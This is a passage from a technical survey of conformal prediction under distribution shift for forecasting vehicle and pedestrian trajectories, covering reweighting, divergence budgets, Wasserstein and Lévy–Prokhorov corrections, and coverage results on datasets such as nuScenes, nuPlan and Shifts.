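4. The new score is thus a random draw from the *n* + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. Its chance of being at or below the weighted 1 − α quantile is at least 1 − α.
5. Replacing the new score with infinity does not change whether it is covered, because moving a score that is already above a quantile further up leaves the quantile where it was.

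If errors in each group follow a Rayleigh distribution, weighting raises the threshold in the example from 2.4 to 2.8 metres and restores overall coverage from 82.5% to 90%. Coverage is still uneven, at about 98% for cars going straight and 82% for turning cars. Group-wise calibration avoids this, so weighting is more useful when the change involves something continuous, such as speed or traffic density, or so many combinations of features that separate groups would have too few cases.

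The example also assumes that the input shows whether a car will turn, for instance because the car is in a turning lane. If it doesn't, the weights can depend on the outcome instead, and each candidate position gets the weight of the manoeuvre that leads there. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as *label shift*, which requires that cars about to turn look the same to the predictor in both districts.

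Weighting makes the threshold less stable because a few heavy cases count for more. A common rule of thumb is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

By this rule, coverage with the 1,000 weighted cases varies between calibration draws as much as it would with 640 unweighted ones, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. With the Rayleigh errors, the true standard deviation is about 1.4 points, because over 90% of the misses come from the heavily weighted turning cars.

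Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and the weighted version with the true weights covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, by about the amount expected from the effective sample size.

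### How reweighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for situations missing from the calibration data. If nobody turns on the calibration road, the weight for turning is 0.5 divided by zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every situation in the new traffic can also occur in the calibration traffic, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates for its own weighting method. Software that ignores the condition and gives all the straight cases equal weight would produce a 2.1-metre disc that covers only about 75% of cars in the new district.

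Too few turns are also a problem. If *m* of the 1,000 calibration cases are turns, a new turning car gets 1/(2*m* + 1) of the total weight. With four turns or fewer, this share is above 10%, so the shares of the finite scores add up to less than 90% and the prediction set for every turning car is the whole plane. With ten turns the threshold is finite, but the effective sample size is only 40.

A common remedy is to *clip* the weights, or cap them at some maximum. This stabilises the threshold but makes the weighted data resemble the new traffic less closely. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a method for choosing the cap while keeping a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn. In one of its examples, a rare group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. A guarantee that depends on the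 largest weight would effectively divide the size of the calibration set by about 21, even though nearly all the weights are close to 1.

Inaccurate weights correct for a different shift from the one that occurred. If the developer expects 30% of cars to turn and the true share is 50%, the threshold is 2.6 metres and coverage is about 86%, better than the 82.5% without weights but still below the target. The total variation bound from the previous section also applies here, with *d* as the distance between the real traffic and the traffic that the weights describe. In this example *d* is 0.2, so the bound guarantees only 70% coverage.

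Changed behaviour is harder to notice. Suppose the developer has the mix exactly right, but drivers in the new district cut corners, so errors on turns grow by half. Coverage with the 2.8-metre disc is then about 76%. The weights depend only on the inputs, so estimating them better would not reveal the problem. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the actual failure rate that depend on both the error in the weights and the change in behaviour. To calculate these bounds, a developer still has to quantify the change in behaviour.

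### A budget for the size of the shift

A developer who can't say which situations will become more common may still be willing to assume a limit on how different the new traffic can be. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) expresses this limit as an *f-divergence*, the average over calibration traffic of *f*(*w*), where *w* is the ratio of new to old probability and *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. The best-known example is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, for which *f*(*w*) = *w* ln *w*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Unlike the weights above, *w* here can cover paths as well as situations, so the limit also allows for changes in behaviour.

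Let β be the coverage of a prediction set in calibration traffic and *b* the shift budget, the largest divergence that the set must withstand. The worst possible coverage is the smallest *z* between 0 and 1 for which

β *f*(*z*/β) + (1 − β) *f*((1 − *z*)/(1 − β)) ≤ *b*

The formula contains no scores because only the split into hits and misses matters. Sorting cases into these two groups can't increase the divergence between old and new traffic (the *data processing inequality*). A shift reaches the limit if it multiplies the probability of every miss by one factor and that of every hit by another.

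For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a 90% set and a budget of 0.05, the condition becomes

*z* ln(*z*/0.9) + (1 − *z*) ln((1 − *z*)/0.1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest solution is *z* = 0.793, so coverage can fall to about 79%. In that worst case, every kind of miss is about twice as common as before. A rise in the share of turning cars from a fifth to a third produces almost the same divergence but lowers coverage only to 87%.

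Another common choice, *f*(*w*) = ½(*w* − 1)², gives a version of the chi-squared divergence and a worst-case coverage of β − √(2*b*β(1 − β)), which is 80.5% for the same budget. Because of the square root, cutting the budget to a quarter only halves the possible drop in coverage, so even a small budget allows a sizeable drop.

To guarantee 90% coverage after the shift, the developer solves the formula for the β whose worst-case coverage is 90%. With a Kullback–Leibler budget of 0.05, β is 96.9%. For 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold is therefore the 970th smallest score instead of the 901st. In the running example of straight and turning cars, the disc grows from 2.4 to 3.1 metres.

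If the real shift is larger than the budget, the guarantee weakens gradually. Cauchois and colleagues show that the same formula, with the real divergence in place of the budget, still gives a lower bound on coverage. With a real divergence of 0.1, twice the budget, coverage is at least about 86%.

If the size of a shift is known but its direction is not, the prediction disc must be larger, because it has to allow for the worst shift of that size. For example, the change from 20% to 50% turning cars has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.22. Allowing for the worst shift of that size requires a 4.3-metre disc, while 2.8 metres are enough with the correct weights.

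### Adding metres: the Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov corrections

An f-divergence budget can exclude a shift that barely changes the scores. If the largest possible error in calibration traffic is 8 metres and one car in a thousand in the new traffic has an error of 8.1 metres, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, because an 8.1-metre error had zero probability in calibration traffic. No finite Kullback–Leibler budget includes this shift. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, criticise f-divergence budgets for this reason and use distances that measure how far scores move.

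The simplest of these is the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, the largest difference within any pair when scores from the old and new traffic are paired to make that difference as small as possible. If the distance is at most η metres, each new score is at most η above its partner. Whenever the old score is within *q*, the new one is within *q* + η, so the correction is to add η to the radius. With η = 0.5, the disc's radius grows from 2.4 to 2.9 metres.

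This distance depends on the most extreme errors. For scores on a single scale, Long and colleagues note that it equals the largest gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. If Rayleigh-distributed errors all grow by half, the gap at the 90th percentile is 1.2 metres, and adding 1.2 metres would restore coverage. But the gap grows without limit at higher percentiles, so the distance is infinite. Real errors have a maximum, but a single U-turn can still determine the distance.

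The *Lévy–Prokhorov* correction handles rare extremes separately. It allows every score to move by up to η and, in addition, a fraction ρ of cases to have any score at all. A disc of radius *q* then covers at least *F*(*q* − η) − ρ of the new cases, where *F* is again the distribution of calibration scores. The corrected threshold is

(quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α + ρ) + η

apart from a small adjustment for the finite number of calibration cases. With ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the developer takes the 95th percentile, 2.8 metres in the running example, and adds half a metre, which gives 3.3 metres. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that no smaller threshold would withstand every shift of this kind. Setting ρ to zero gives the Wasserstein correction, and setting η to zero gives a budget in total variation distance.

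The developer can set the budget for whole trajectories instead of scores, but the budget may change when converted to one for scores. An f-divergence budget carries over unchanged because of the data processing inequality, which *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses in its algorithms. For a budget in metres, if moving a trajectory by one metre can change its score by up to *k* metres, Aolaritei and colleagues' result requires adding *k*η. With a neural network, *k* can be large because a small change in a car's past track may switch the predicted path from straight on to a turn. Stating the budget in terms of prediction errors avoids this problem.

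### When the threshold becomes infinite

All these corrections raise the threshold, and some can raise it above the largest calibration score. The prediction set is then the whole plane, which keeps the guarantee but is useless for planning.

| Correction for a 90% target | What the developer supplies | Disc radius | The set is the whole plane if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.4 m | there are fewer than nine calibration cases |
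| Weights | Old and new shares of turns (20% and 50%) | 2.8 m | the new case holds more than 10% of the total weight |
| Kullback–Leibler | *b* = 0.05 | 3.1 m | *b* is above 0.37, with 1,000 cases |
| Wasserstein | η = 0.5 m | 2.9 m | there are fewer than nine calibration cases |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ρ = 0.05, η = 0.5 m | 3.3 m | ρ is 0.1 or more |

With a 90% target, ρ must be below 0.1 however much data there is, because if a tenth of all cases can have any score, those cases alone can account for the 10% of misses that the target permits. With a 99% target, ρ must be below 0.01. Raising the share of turning cars from 20% to 50% changes the traffic distribution by a total variation distance of 0.3, and a budget of that size would make the threshold infinite. The distance between the score distributions is just under 0.1, which gives a finite disc, but one with a radius of 4.5 metres.

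For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the largest usable budget grows with the amount of calibration data, from 0.15 with 100 cases to 0.37 with 1,000. A stricter coverage target reduces it much more, to 0.014 for a 99% target with 1,000 cases. A planner that needs very rare misses can therefore protect against only small shifts unless it has far more calibration data.

Long and colleagues combine the Lévy–Prokhorov correction with their two-level guarantee, so the margins of the two add up. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the two-level guarantee already uses the 94th percentile, which leaves room for a ρ of at most 0.06.

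### Where the weights or the budget come from

These guarantees are conditional. Weighted prediction sets have 90% coverage if the weights describe the new traffic, and budget methods do if the real shift is within the budget. Recordings from the old traffic can't confirm either condition. Long and colleagues accept this objection. They write that none of the methods they compare is free of assumptions, and they list as an open problem how to estimate the budget from data and include the estimation error in the guarantee. There are three main replies to it.

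**Estimation from unlabelled data.** Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new traffic, but not outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it assigns probability *p* to an input being new, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are proportional to the weight. In the wing-section test, weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage, about the same as the true weights. But that test had only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers still gave about 2% of the cases a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, so the researchers had to clip the probabilities.

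A good classifier given a trajectory predictor's inputs would recognise a new city from its map every time, so all the calibration cases would have weights close to zero. One solution is to compute the weights from a short summary of the situation, such as the type of junction and the speed. Tibshirani and colleagues show that this is valid if only the distribution of the summary has changed. Using fewer features in the summary makes the weights easier to estimate, but requires more of the remaining differences between cities to be irrelevant to the errors.

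*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) relies less on accurate weights because it also models how the scores depend on the situation. It averages the model's predictions over the new inputs and uses the weighted calibration data to correct the model's errors. This approach is *doubly robust*, meaning that a good model can make up for poor weights and vice versa. Like all methods that use only inputs from the new traffic, it can't correct for changed behaviour.

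*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also works with unlabelled data but estimates the loss of coverage. Its bound uses the *1-Wasserstein distance*, which measures the average distance scores move rather than the maximum. However, it bounds the loss averaged over all coverage targets from 0 to 100%, so the loss at a 90% target could exceed the bound. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the same distance to bound the loss at a single target. It also requires a limit on how tightly the calibration scores cluster, since a small movement can carry many clustered scores across the threshold.

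Trajectory prediction has an advantage over many other applications because, a few seconds after each prediction, the vehicle's own sensors show where the road user went. A fleet that has driven in the new district therefore has scores as well as inputs, and can calibrate on them once it has enough scenes. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is an online rule that uses these outcomes continually, enlarging the sets after a miss and shrinking them after a hit. Weights are most useful before the fleet arrives, when maps and traffic counts may already show how common each type of junction is.

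**Validation data.** Cauchois and colleagues use the existing data to estimate how much shift to allow for. They reason that future traffic could shift at least as much as existing traffic varies, so the prediction sets should also work for the hardest parts of the existing data. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a random direction in the space of inputs, for example one that combines speed and distance to the junction.
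2. Among all slices of the data across that direction that hold at least a set share of the cases, such as 20%, find the one with the lowest coverage.
3. Repeat for many directions, and raise the threshold until the worst slice reaches 90% coverage in most of them.
4. Calculate which budget would have produced the same threshold.

If the worst slice is the turning cars, the threshold rises to 3.3 metres, which corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler budget of about 0.07. A faster version fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs and searches only in the direction of increasing error. Cauchois and colleagues describe the approach as heuristic. It protects against an increase in the hardest kinds of traffic already in the calibration data, but a calibration set from dry roads gives little information about how much snow would increase the errors.

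A developer with recordings from the new traffic can measure the shift directly, and some robotics researchers estimate it by comparing simulators. But the guarantee does not account for error in this estimate, and the estimate applies only to the shift that was measured. Long and colleagues tested their correction on photographs with added noise, blur or fog. With the Lévy–Prokhorov budget they chose, the basic version reached 90% coverage at the mildest of five levels of damage. As the damage increased, its coverage fell below the target, but less steeply than that of uncorrected sets, which dropped from 87% to 50% as noise increased.

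The developer can also treat the budget as a specification, starting from the largest disc that the planner can tolerate and calculating how much shift it can withstand. In the running example, a 3-metre disc keeps 90% coverage under any shift with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to 0.037. This doesn't show whether real shifts are that small, and it can make the disc look more fragile than it is. If only the share of turning cars changes, the same disc keeps 90% coverage until 63% of cars turn, a shift with a divergence of about 0.44. Because the divergence alone can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, a developer who knows something about the direction of the change should use it, for instance by weighting for the expected mix and keeping a smaller budget for changes in behaviour.

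### Use on trajectory data

Researchers have applied both families to trajectories, though not always to forecasts of road users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use weighted conformal prediction to classify whole trajectories by whether they satisfy a rule. They first compress each trajectory into a list of *p* numbers. To get its weight, they divide the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the old data by the same distance in the new data, and raise the ratio to the power *p*. They clip the weights and monitor the effective sample size. The exponent magnifies errors in the ratio. If *p* is 20, overestimating the ratio by 10% multiplies the weight by 6.7.

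Wang and colleagues report better coverage with the correction than without it, but their task suits the method unusually well. Whether a trajectory satisfies a fixed rule depends only on the trajectory, so the relation between input and outcome can't change and the shift is a covariate shift by construction. In forecasts of what a driver will do next, that relation can change when drivers' behaviour changes.

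Budget methods have been applied to tasks closer to forecasting. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) combines an f-divergence budget with a learned trajectory predictor to check whether a running system is likely to break a safety rule. One version calibrates a single score for the whole rule, while the other calibrates each part of the rule at each moment and combines the results. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses f-divergence and Lévy–Prokhorov budgets for planning with generative models. Long and colleagues applied the Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov corrections to vehicle forecasts on nuScenes. They calibrated on straight driving, tested on turns, and supplied the budget as an input.

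## Tests on recorded traffic: manoeuvres, speeds and types of road scene

Researchers can run a first test of distribution shift on a single dataset. They sort its recordings by a property such as manoeuvre or speed, calibrate on one part and measure coverage on another. In the nuScenes experiment by Long and colleagues, discs calibrated to contain the true positions of 90% of vehicles driving straight contained those of only 66.9% of turning vehicles.

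### From straight driving to turns

Long and colleagues used one of the simplest predictors, which extrapolates a vehicle's present speed and heading without using the map or any information about other road users. It uses 2 seconds of past motion to predict the vehicle's position 6 seconds later. Over 49,787 recorded trajectories, the distance between the predicted and true positions had a median of 9.4 metres and a 90th percentile of 23.8 metres.

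The first experiment used calibration and test cases from the same mix of traffic. Over 1,000 trials with 1,000 calibration cases each, the discs had an average radius of 24.0 metres and covered 90.1% of the test cases. The second experiment used only straight driving for calibration and turns for testing. The 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 metres on straight driving and 29.7 metres on turns. The miss rate rose to 33.1%, more than three times the permitted 10%, and coverage was below 90% in all 1,000 trials.

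The 90th percentile grew by a factor of 1.47. If errors on turns followed a Rayleigh distribution, this growth would reduce coverage to about 65.5%, close to the measured 66.9%. An exponential distribution would have predicted 79%. The calculation depends only on how turning errors are spread between about 20 and 30 metres, where the Rayleigh curve happens to fit. The fit doesn't extend to the whole dataset, in which the 90th percentile is 2.5 times the median, compared with 1.8 times for a Rayleigh distribution.

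Even without a shift in traffic, a disc calibrated on all of nuScenes would miss more than 10% of turns. This mixed data gives a 24.0-metre disc, but 90% coverage of turns requires 29.7 metres.

Long and colleagues also tested the Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov corrections. In these, η is the distance added to the radius and ρ is the fraction of cases that may have any score. Most versions include a margin in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, which either raises the percentile or adds about 3 metres.

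| Correction | Budget | Average radius | Turning vehicles covered | Trials with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, no margin | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Wasserstein, higher percentile | η = 8 m | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| Wasserstein, added metres | η = 8 m | 31.5 m | 92.3% | 99.1% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, added metres | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 33.1 m | 94.1% | 99.9% |
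| Lévy–Prokhorov, higher percentile | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |

All the corrections restored average coverage, but their discs had 2.2 to 3.3 times the area of the uncorrected ones. Long and colleagues found that every budget that met the target on average gave a radius of 30 to 31 metres. This is expected, because covering 90% of turns takes a radius of 29.7 metres, however the developer chooses it.

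The experiment therefore can't show whether a developer without recordings of turns would have chosen a suitable budget. The Wasserstein budget of 8 metres was too small. The gap between the two 90th percentiles alone is 9.5 metres, so the real shift exceeded the budget and the guarantee didn't apply. Adding 8 metres to the uncorrected radius gives 28.3 metres, just short of what the turns required. The discs still reached the target because the margin for unlucky calibration sets covered the shortfall. A developer who had recordings of turns could calibrate on them separately and would not need a budget for this shift.

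The 66.9% also depends on the choice of predictor, so it is a limited guide to how other systems would perform. This split is particularly hard for a predictor that assumes a constant heading, because it will get turns wrong. A trained network with a map should predict many of the turns correctly, but it may still lose as much coverage, because coverage depends on how much errors grow relative to the calibration errors. If a network's errors were 2 metres on straight roads and 5 metres on turns, the Rayleigh formula would give 31% coverage on turns, even though both errors are far smaller than those in the experiment.

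Long and colleagues found that the same predictor's 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore, so a disc calibrated in one city would have had nearly the same coverage in the other. They explain that the errors of a constant-velocity forecast depend on how vehicles move, not where they are. The predictor has also learned nothing about Boston that could be wrong in Singapore. A network trained on one city's maps and driving habits could behave differently, so the result is weak evidence about trained predictors.

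Long and colleagues call both tests covariate shifts. The split by manoeuvre is a covariate shift only if 2 seconds of past motion show whether a car is about to turn, and they may not.

### From low speed to high speed

Another nuScenes test found the opposite effect. Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, calibrated 90% prediction sets on vehicles moving at less than 5 metres per second. Coverage was 89.7% on other slow vehicles and 99.8% on 8,644 faster ones. They conclude that coverage holds up or improves under a shift in speed, "never under-covering".

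Their predictor is a neural network that outputs a choice between possible paths, a bounded drift around each path, and random noise. To calculate the score, they take the error from the nearest path, subtract the drift the network allows for, and divide the rest by the predicted noise. The threshold is therefore a multiple of the predicted noise, and the size of the prediction set in metres varies from vehicle to vehicle.

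Zhang and Alanwar attribute the high coverage to fast traffic being more predictable, with straighter paths and fewer alternatives. Their measurements suggest that the sets for fast vehicles may instead have covered 99.8% of cases mainly because they were very large. The network's predicted noise was about 94 times as large for fast vehicles as for stationary ones, and the part of the output that separates alternative paths was about 370 times as large. If a parked car pulls out when the network predicts almost no noise, even a small error gives a very high score. A threshold that allows for such cases becomes a large distance when it is multiplied by the predicted noise of a fast car. Zhang and Alanwar report the coverage for this test but not the size of the sets.

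They also report only one direction, from slow to fast, but their result limits how high coverage could be in the other direction. The low-speed threshold covered 89.7% of slow vehicles and 99.8% of fast ones. A threshold calibrated at high speed to cover only 90% of fast vehicles would have to be lower, so it could cover at most 89.7% of the slow vehicles, and would probably cover fewer. How many fewer depends on how the low-speed scores are distributed, but the experiment doesn't establish the claim that coverage never falls under a shift in speed.

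Zhang and Alanwar introduce the test by stating that the conformal guarantee needs "only exchangeability, not identical distributions". This is a mistake, because if swapping two cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged, both cases must have the same distribution. Exchangeable cases don't have to be independent, though. For example, each card dealt from a shuffled deck is equally likely to be any of the 52, but the first card affects what the second can be. Slow and fast vehicles have different distributions, so they are not exchangeable, and the guarantee did not cover the 99.8% result.

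Their second test used ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings from five places. They trained the network on four places and held out the fifth, repeating this for each place. They then calibrated on half of the recordings from the held-out place and tested on the other half. Coverage ranged from 89.5% to 94.5% and averaged 90.9%. The result confirms that conformal prediction keeps its coverage with a predictor trained elsewhere, provided that the calibration data come from the new traffic. Their paper presents it more broadly, as evidence of robustness to a change of scene.

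The pedestrian results also vary enough to make small differences hard to interpret. For the ETH recordings, Zhang and Alanwar report coverage of 94.5% in one table and 89.0% in another, and describe the same half-and-half split for both. This 5.5-point difference is about as large as many of the effects such tests are meant to detect.

### Coverage by type of road scene

*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* divides nuPlan into four types of driving and uses the copula method to calibrate GameFormer's predictions separately for each type. GameFormer is a network that predicts several possible paths for each vehicle over 8 seconds. This table gives the coverage of whole paths and the average area of the prediction regions in square metres.

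| Type of driving | 80% target: coverage | Area | 90% target: coverage | Area | 95% target: coverage | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 | 96.9% | 96 | 99.0% | 529 |
| "Roundabout" | 84.8% | 41 | 92.8% | 118 | 96.5% | 390 |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 69 | 88.3% | 233 | 93.7% | 657 |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 | 91.6% | 691 | 95.8% | 1,313 |

At the 90% target, regions at intersections had about seven times the area of those in normal driving and still had lower coverage. A single set of regions for all traffic would be too large for most normal driving or too small for many intersections. The researchers didn't apply the regions from one type of driving to another, so the table doesn't show how much coverage would fall if the size stayed the same.

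The "roundabout" group consists of nuPlan recordings tagged as being on or passing through a pick-up and drop-off area, so its figures may have little to do with roundabouts. The "normal driving" group includes stationary vehicles. Many tags, such as "behind long vehicle", describe what the recording vehicle is doing, and its neighbours may be doing something else.

The definition of coverage is also generous. A case counts as a hit if the true path stays within the regions around any one of the predicted paths, even if the network assigned that path a low probability. The areas are averages over the predicted paths, so a planner that has to avoid the regions around all of them may lose several times the area listed in the table.

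Coverage for lane changes fell slightly short of the two stricter targets, at 88.3% and 93.7%. This could be due to an unlucky calibration draw or to a mismatch between calibration and testing. In calibration, the researchers chose the nearest predicted path separately at each time step, and separately for errors along and across the road. In testing, a single predicted path had to succeed at every time step and in both directions. The errors used to size the regions were therefore smaller than the errors the regions had to contain in testing. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction across the two directions, but this enlarges the regions and may explain part of the excess coverage in normal driving.

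Raising the target from 90% to 95% multiplied the area by 1.9 at intersections and by 5.5 in normal driving. For a disc with Rayleigh errors at a single moment, the same change would increase the area by only 30%. Part of the difference may come from how the copula method divides the permitted error over the time steps. The difference also suggests that normal driving contains a few very large errors, as when a car that has been following its lane suddenly does something else. Such errors would greatly increase the area for any budget method that moves to a higher percentile.

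Motorway driving is more uniform. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* reports tests on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. With a 95% target and predictions up to 5 seconds ahead, two versions of the model achieved coverage of 95.4% and 95.7%. The calibration set had 685 cases and the test set 2,747, so if the cases were independent, coverage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points.

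These averages give little information about distribution shift. The researchers split their held-out data into validation and calibration sets with the same proportions of each scenario, and their main results don't separate lane changes from lane keeping. Average coverage of 95.4% means that 4.6% of cases are misses, so a manoeuvre that makes up less than 4.6% of cases could in principle fall outside its predicted region every time without changing that average.

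### Earlier and later seconds of the same scene

In an older experiment, *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) divided recordings by time. They calibrated on the first 13 seconds of each of 100 nuScenes scenes and tested on the last 5.5 seconds. For 200 scenes from Waymo Open Motion, they calibrated on the first 7 seconds and tested on the last 3. They aimed for the three road users nearest to the ego vehicle to all be inside their regions at the same time in 95% of cases. Assuming the three act independently given the past, this requires about 98.3% coverage for each.

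The tests compared three ways of constructing the regions, all using the neural network Trajectron++ to predict up to 3 seconds ahead. One baseline uses the network's uncalibrated probabilities, and the other uses split conformal prediction. The third, the proposed method, estimates the range of likely steering and acceleration, adjusts it as new errors are observed, and calculates which positions a vehicle could reach. Each coverage figure below is the lowest across the six time steps.

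| Method | Lowest coverage, nuScenes | Lowest coverage, Waymo | Area at 0.5 s, nuScenes | Area at 3 s, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own probabilities | 81.6% | 93.7% | 57 m² | 4,285 m² |
| Split conformal prediction | 96.8% | 95.5% | 425 m² | 1,814 m² |
| Muthali and colleagues | 96.2% | 96.5% | 39 m² | 3,713 m² |

Both calibrated methods met the 95% target on both datasets. The uncalibrated method missed it by 13 points on nuScenes and by just over one point on Waymo. At 1.5 seconds, where its coverage was lowest, its regions still averaged 886 square metres, compared with 462 for the method by Muthali and colleagues, which covered 96.8% of cases. The uncalibrated regions must therefore often have been the wrong size for the case, with some larger than necessary and others too small.

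The experiment is a mild test of distribution shift, because the later seconds of a scene have the same road and weather as the earlier ones, and mostly the same road users. Coverage is also measured separately at each time step, so the chance that all three road users stay within their regions throughout the 3 seconds may be lower. The results support calibration on very recent traffic from the same place, but they don't show how well a threshold works when a developer sets it once and then uses it elsewhere.

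### Difficult cases without a label

All of these comparisons rely on categories that someone can define and observe. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, consider cases where this isn't possible. In their example, nine out of ten pedestrians crossing a street at night are sober and walk predictably, and the tenth is drunk. Predictions could reach 90% average coverage and still miss every drunk pedestrian. The vehicle can't calibrate separately for the two groups because it can't tell directly who is drunk.

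It can, however, observe how well its recent predictions for each person have worked. The method by Zhou and colleagues has three steps.

1. For each pedestrian, start with a band around the predicted path and adjust its width by adaptive conformal inference (ACI).
2. For each complete path in the calibration set, find the extra width that would have kept the whole path inside its band.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of these extra widths and add it to the band of every new pedestrian.

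The first step gives erratic pedestrians wider bands, and the other two guarantee coverage of the whole path, averaged over all pedestrians. In the version the researchers mainly tested, the extra width is a multiple of the band's own width, so pedestrians who are hard to predict also get a larger margin.

Zhou and colleagues compared methods on the paths of 1,291 pedestrians over 20 time steps, with random movements added to 10% of the paths. All the methods achieved 90% coverage overall. Their method covered more of the erratic paths than one that used a single score per path without individual adjustment, and its bands were fairly narrow. A Bonferroni method produced bands too wide to be informative.

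The pedestrians came from a crowd simulator, so this is not evidence about recorded traffic. The method also predicted only one step ahead and observed each new position before predicting the next, so it got quick feedback. A vehicle predicting 6 seconds ahead has to wait 6 seconds to learn whether the final predicted position was right, and a pedestrian may have finished crossing by then. The guarantee still applies only to the average, because Zhou and colleagues do not prove a minimum coverage over the whole path for the erratic group.

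### From a divided dataset to a change in traffic

When both parts of a test come from one dataset, they share the same kinds of sensors, labelling and predictor, which makes it easier to attribute a loss of coverage to the traffic. However, this leaves out some of what changes when a vehicle moves to a new place. In the speed test by Zhang and Alanwar, for example, the network was trained on nuScenes with no limit on speed, and only the calibration was restricted to slow vehicles. A network trained only on slow traffic might make larger errors and also give less accurate uncertainty estimates.

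Calibration and test cases sorted by manoeuvre can still come from the same scene. In the test by Long and colleagues, a car could supply a calibration case while driving straight and a test case when it turned a few seconds later. The radius of the uncorrected discs had a standard deviation of 0.7 metres across trials, but every trial drew on the same collection of recordings. The radius could vary more across recordings from new scenes.

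The size of the measured loss also depends on how researchers split the data. Long and colleagues split it by manoeuvre after finding that a change of city made almost no difference. This is reasonable for demonstrating a correction, which requires a shift that causes a loss, but it means that 66.9% is an example of what happens under a large shift, not an estimate for a typical one.

A change from no turns to nothing but turns is also more extreme than an autonomous vehicle would normally meet. Interpolating between the radii and coverage figures that Long and colleagues report gives a rough estimate for a more realistic case. A disc with a radius of 23.2 metres would cover about 93.5% of vehicles driving straight and 76% of those turning. If a fifth of the traffic turns, overall coverage is 90%. If the autonomous vehicle moves to a district where half the traffic turns, coverage falls to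 about 85%.

This estimate assumes that turns in the new district resemble those in nuScenes. Splitting nuScenes cannot test that assumption, because the dataset contains no recordings of drivers in that district.

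## Tests on recorded traffic: new cities, weather and datasets

Researchers test how well a predictor works with unfamiliar drivers and streets by training it in one place and running it on recordings from another. Errors nearly always grow. They grew by 15% to 40% in the largest test with a single fleet, and they can more than double between datasets. None of these studies sizes prediction sets in one place and measures their coverage in another, so the loss of coverage can only be estimated from the growth in error.

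### From dry Moscow to other places

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 scenes recorded in six places by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each scene contains 5 seconds of past motion and the next 5 seconds, which the model must predict, with positions given five times a second. The recordings come from summer, autumn and winter. In the standard split, all training scenes come from one city and one kind of weather.

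| Part | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | Dry | 388,406 |
| Familiar test set | Moscow | Dry | 26,865 |
| Shifted development set | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Shifted test set | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | Dry, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

Malinin and colleagues tested two types of neural network that each predicted up to five paths. On dry Moscow roads, the nearest predicted end point was 1.5 to 1.7 metres from the true position after 5 seconds. This error was 31% to 40% larger in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. On the development sets, it was 15% to 23% larger in the three other places than in Moscow. Averaging five networks reduced most of the errors, but the percentage increases stayed about the same. The networks are old, so the errors in metres are mainly of historical interest.

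The shifted parts change place and weather together, but mostly place. By the published counts, only 2,057 test scenes from outside Moscow have any rain, sleet or snow, so at least 79% of the shifted test set is dry. The standard split leaves out wet and snowy scenes from Moscow, although the test data contain 3,669 of them. Comparing these with dry Moscow scenes would isolate the effect of weather. The split does not separate scenes by season.

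The whole fleet used the same perception software, which removes many of the differences in sensors and labels that complicate comparisons between datasets. But Malinin and colleagues favoured scenes that the fleet's own predictor had got wrong and places where the fleet drove less often, so errors may grow by a different amount in ordinary driving.

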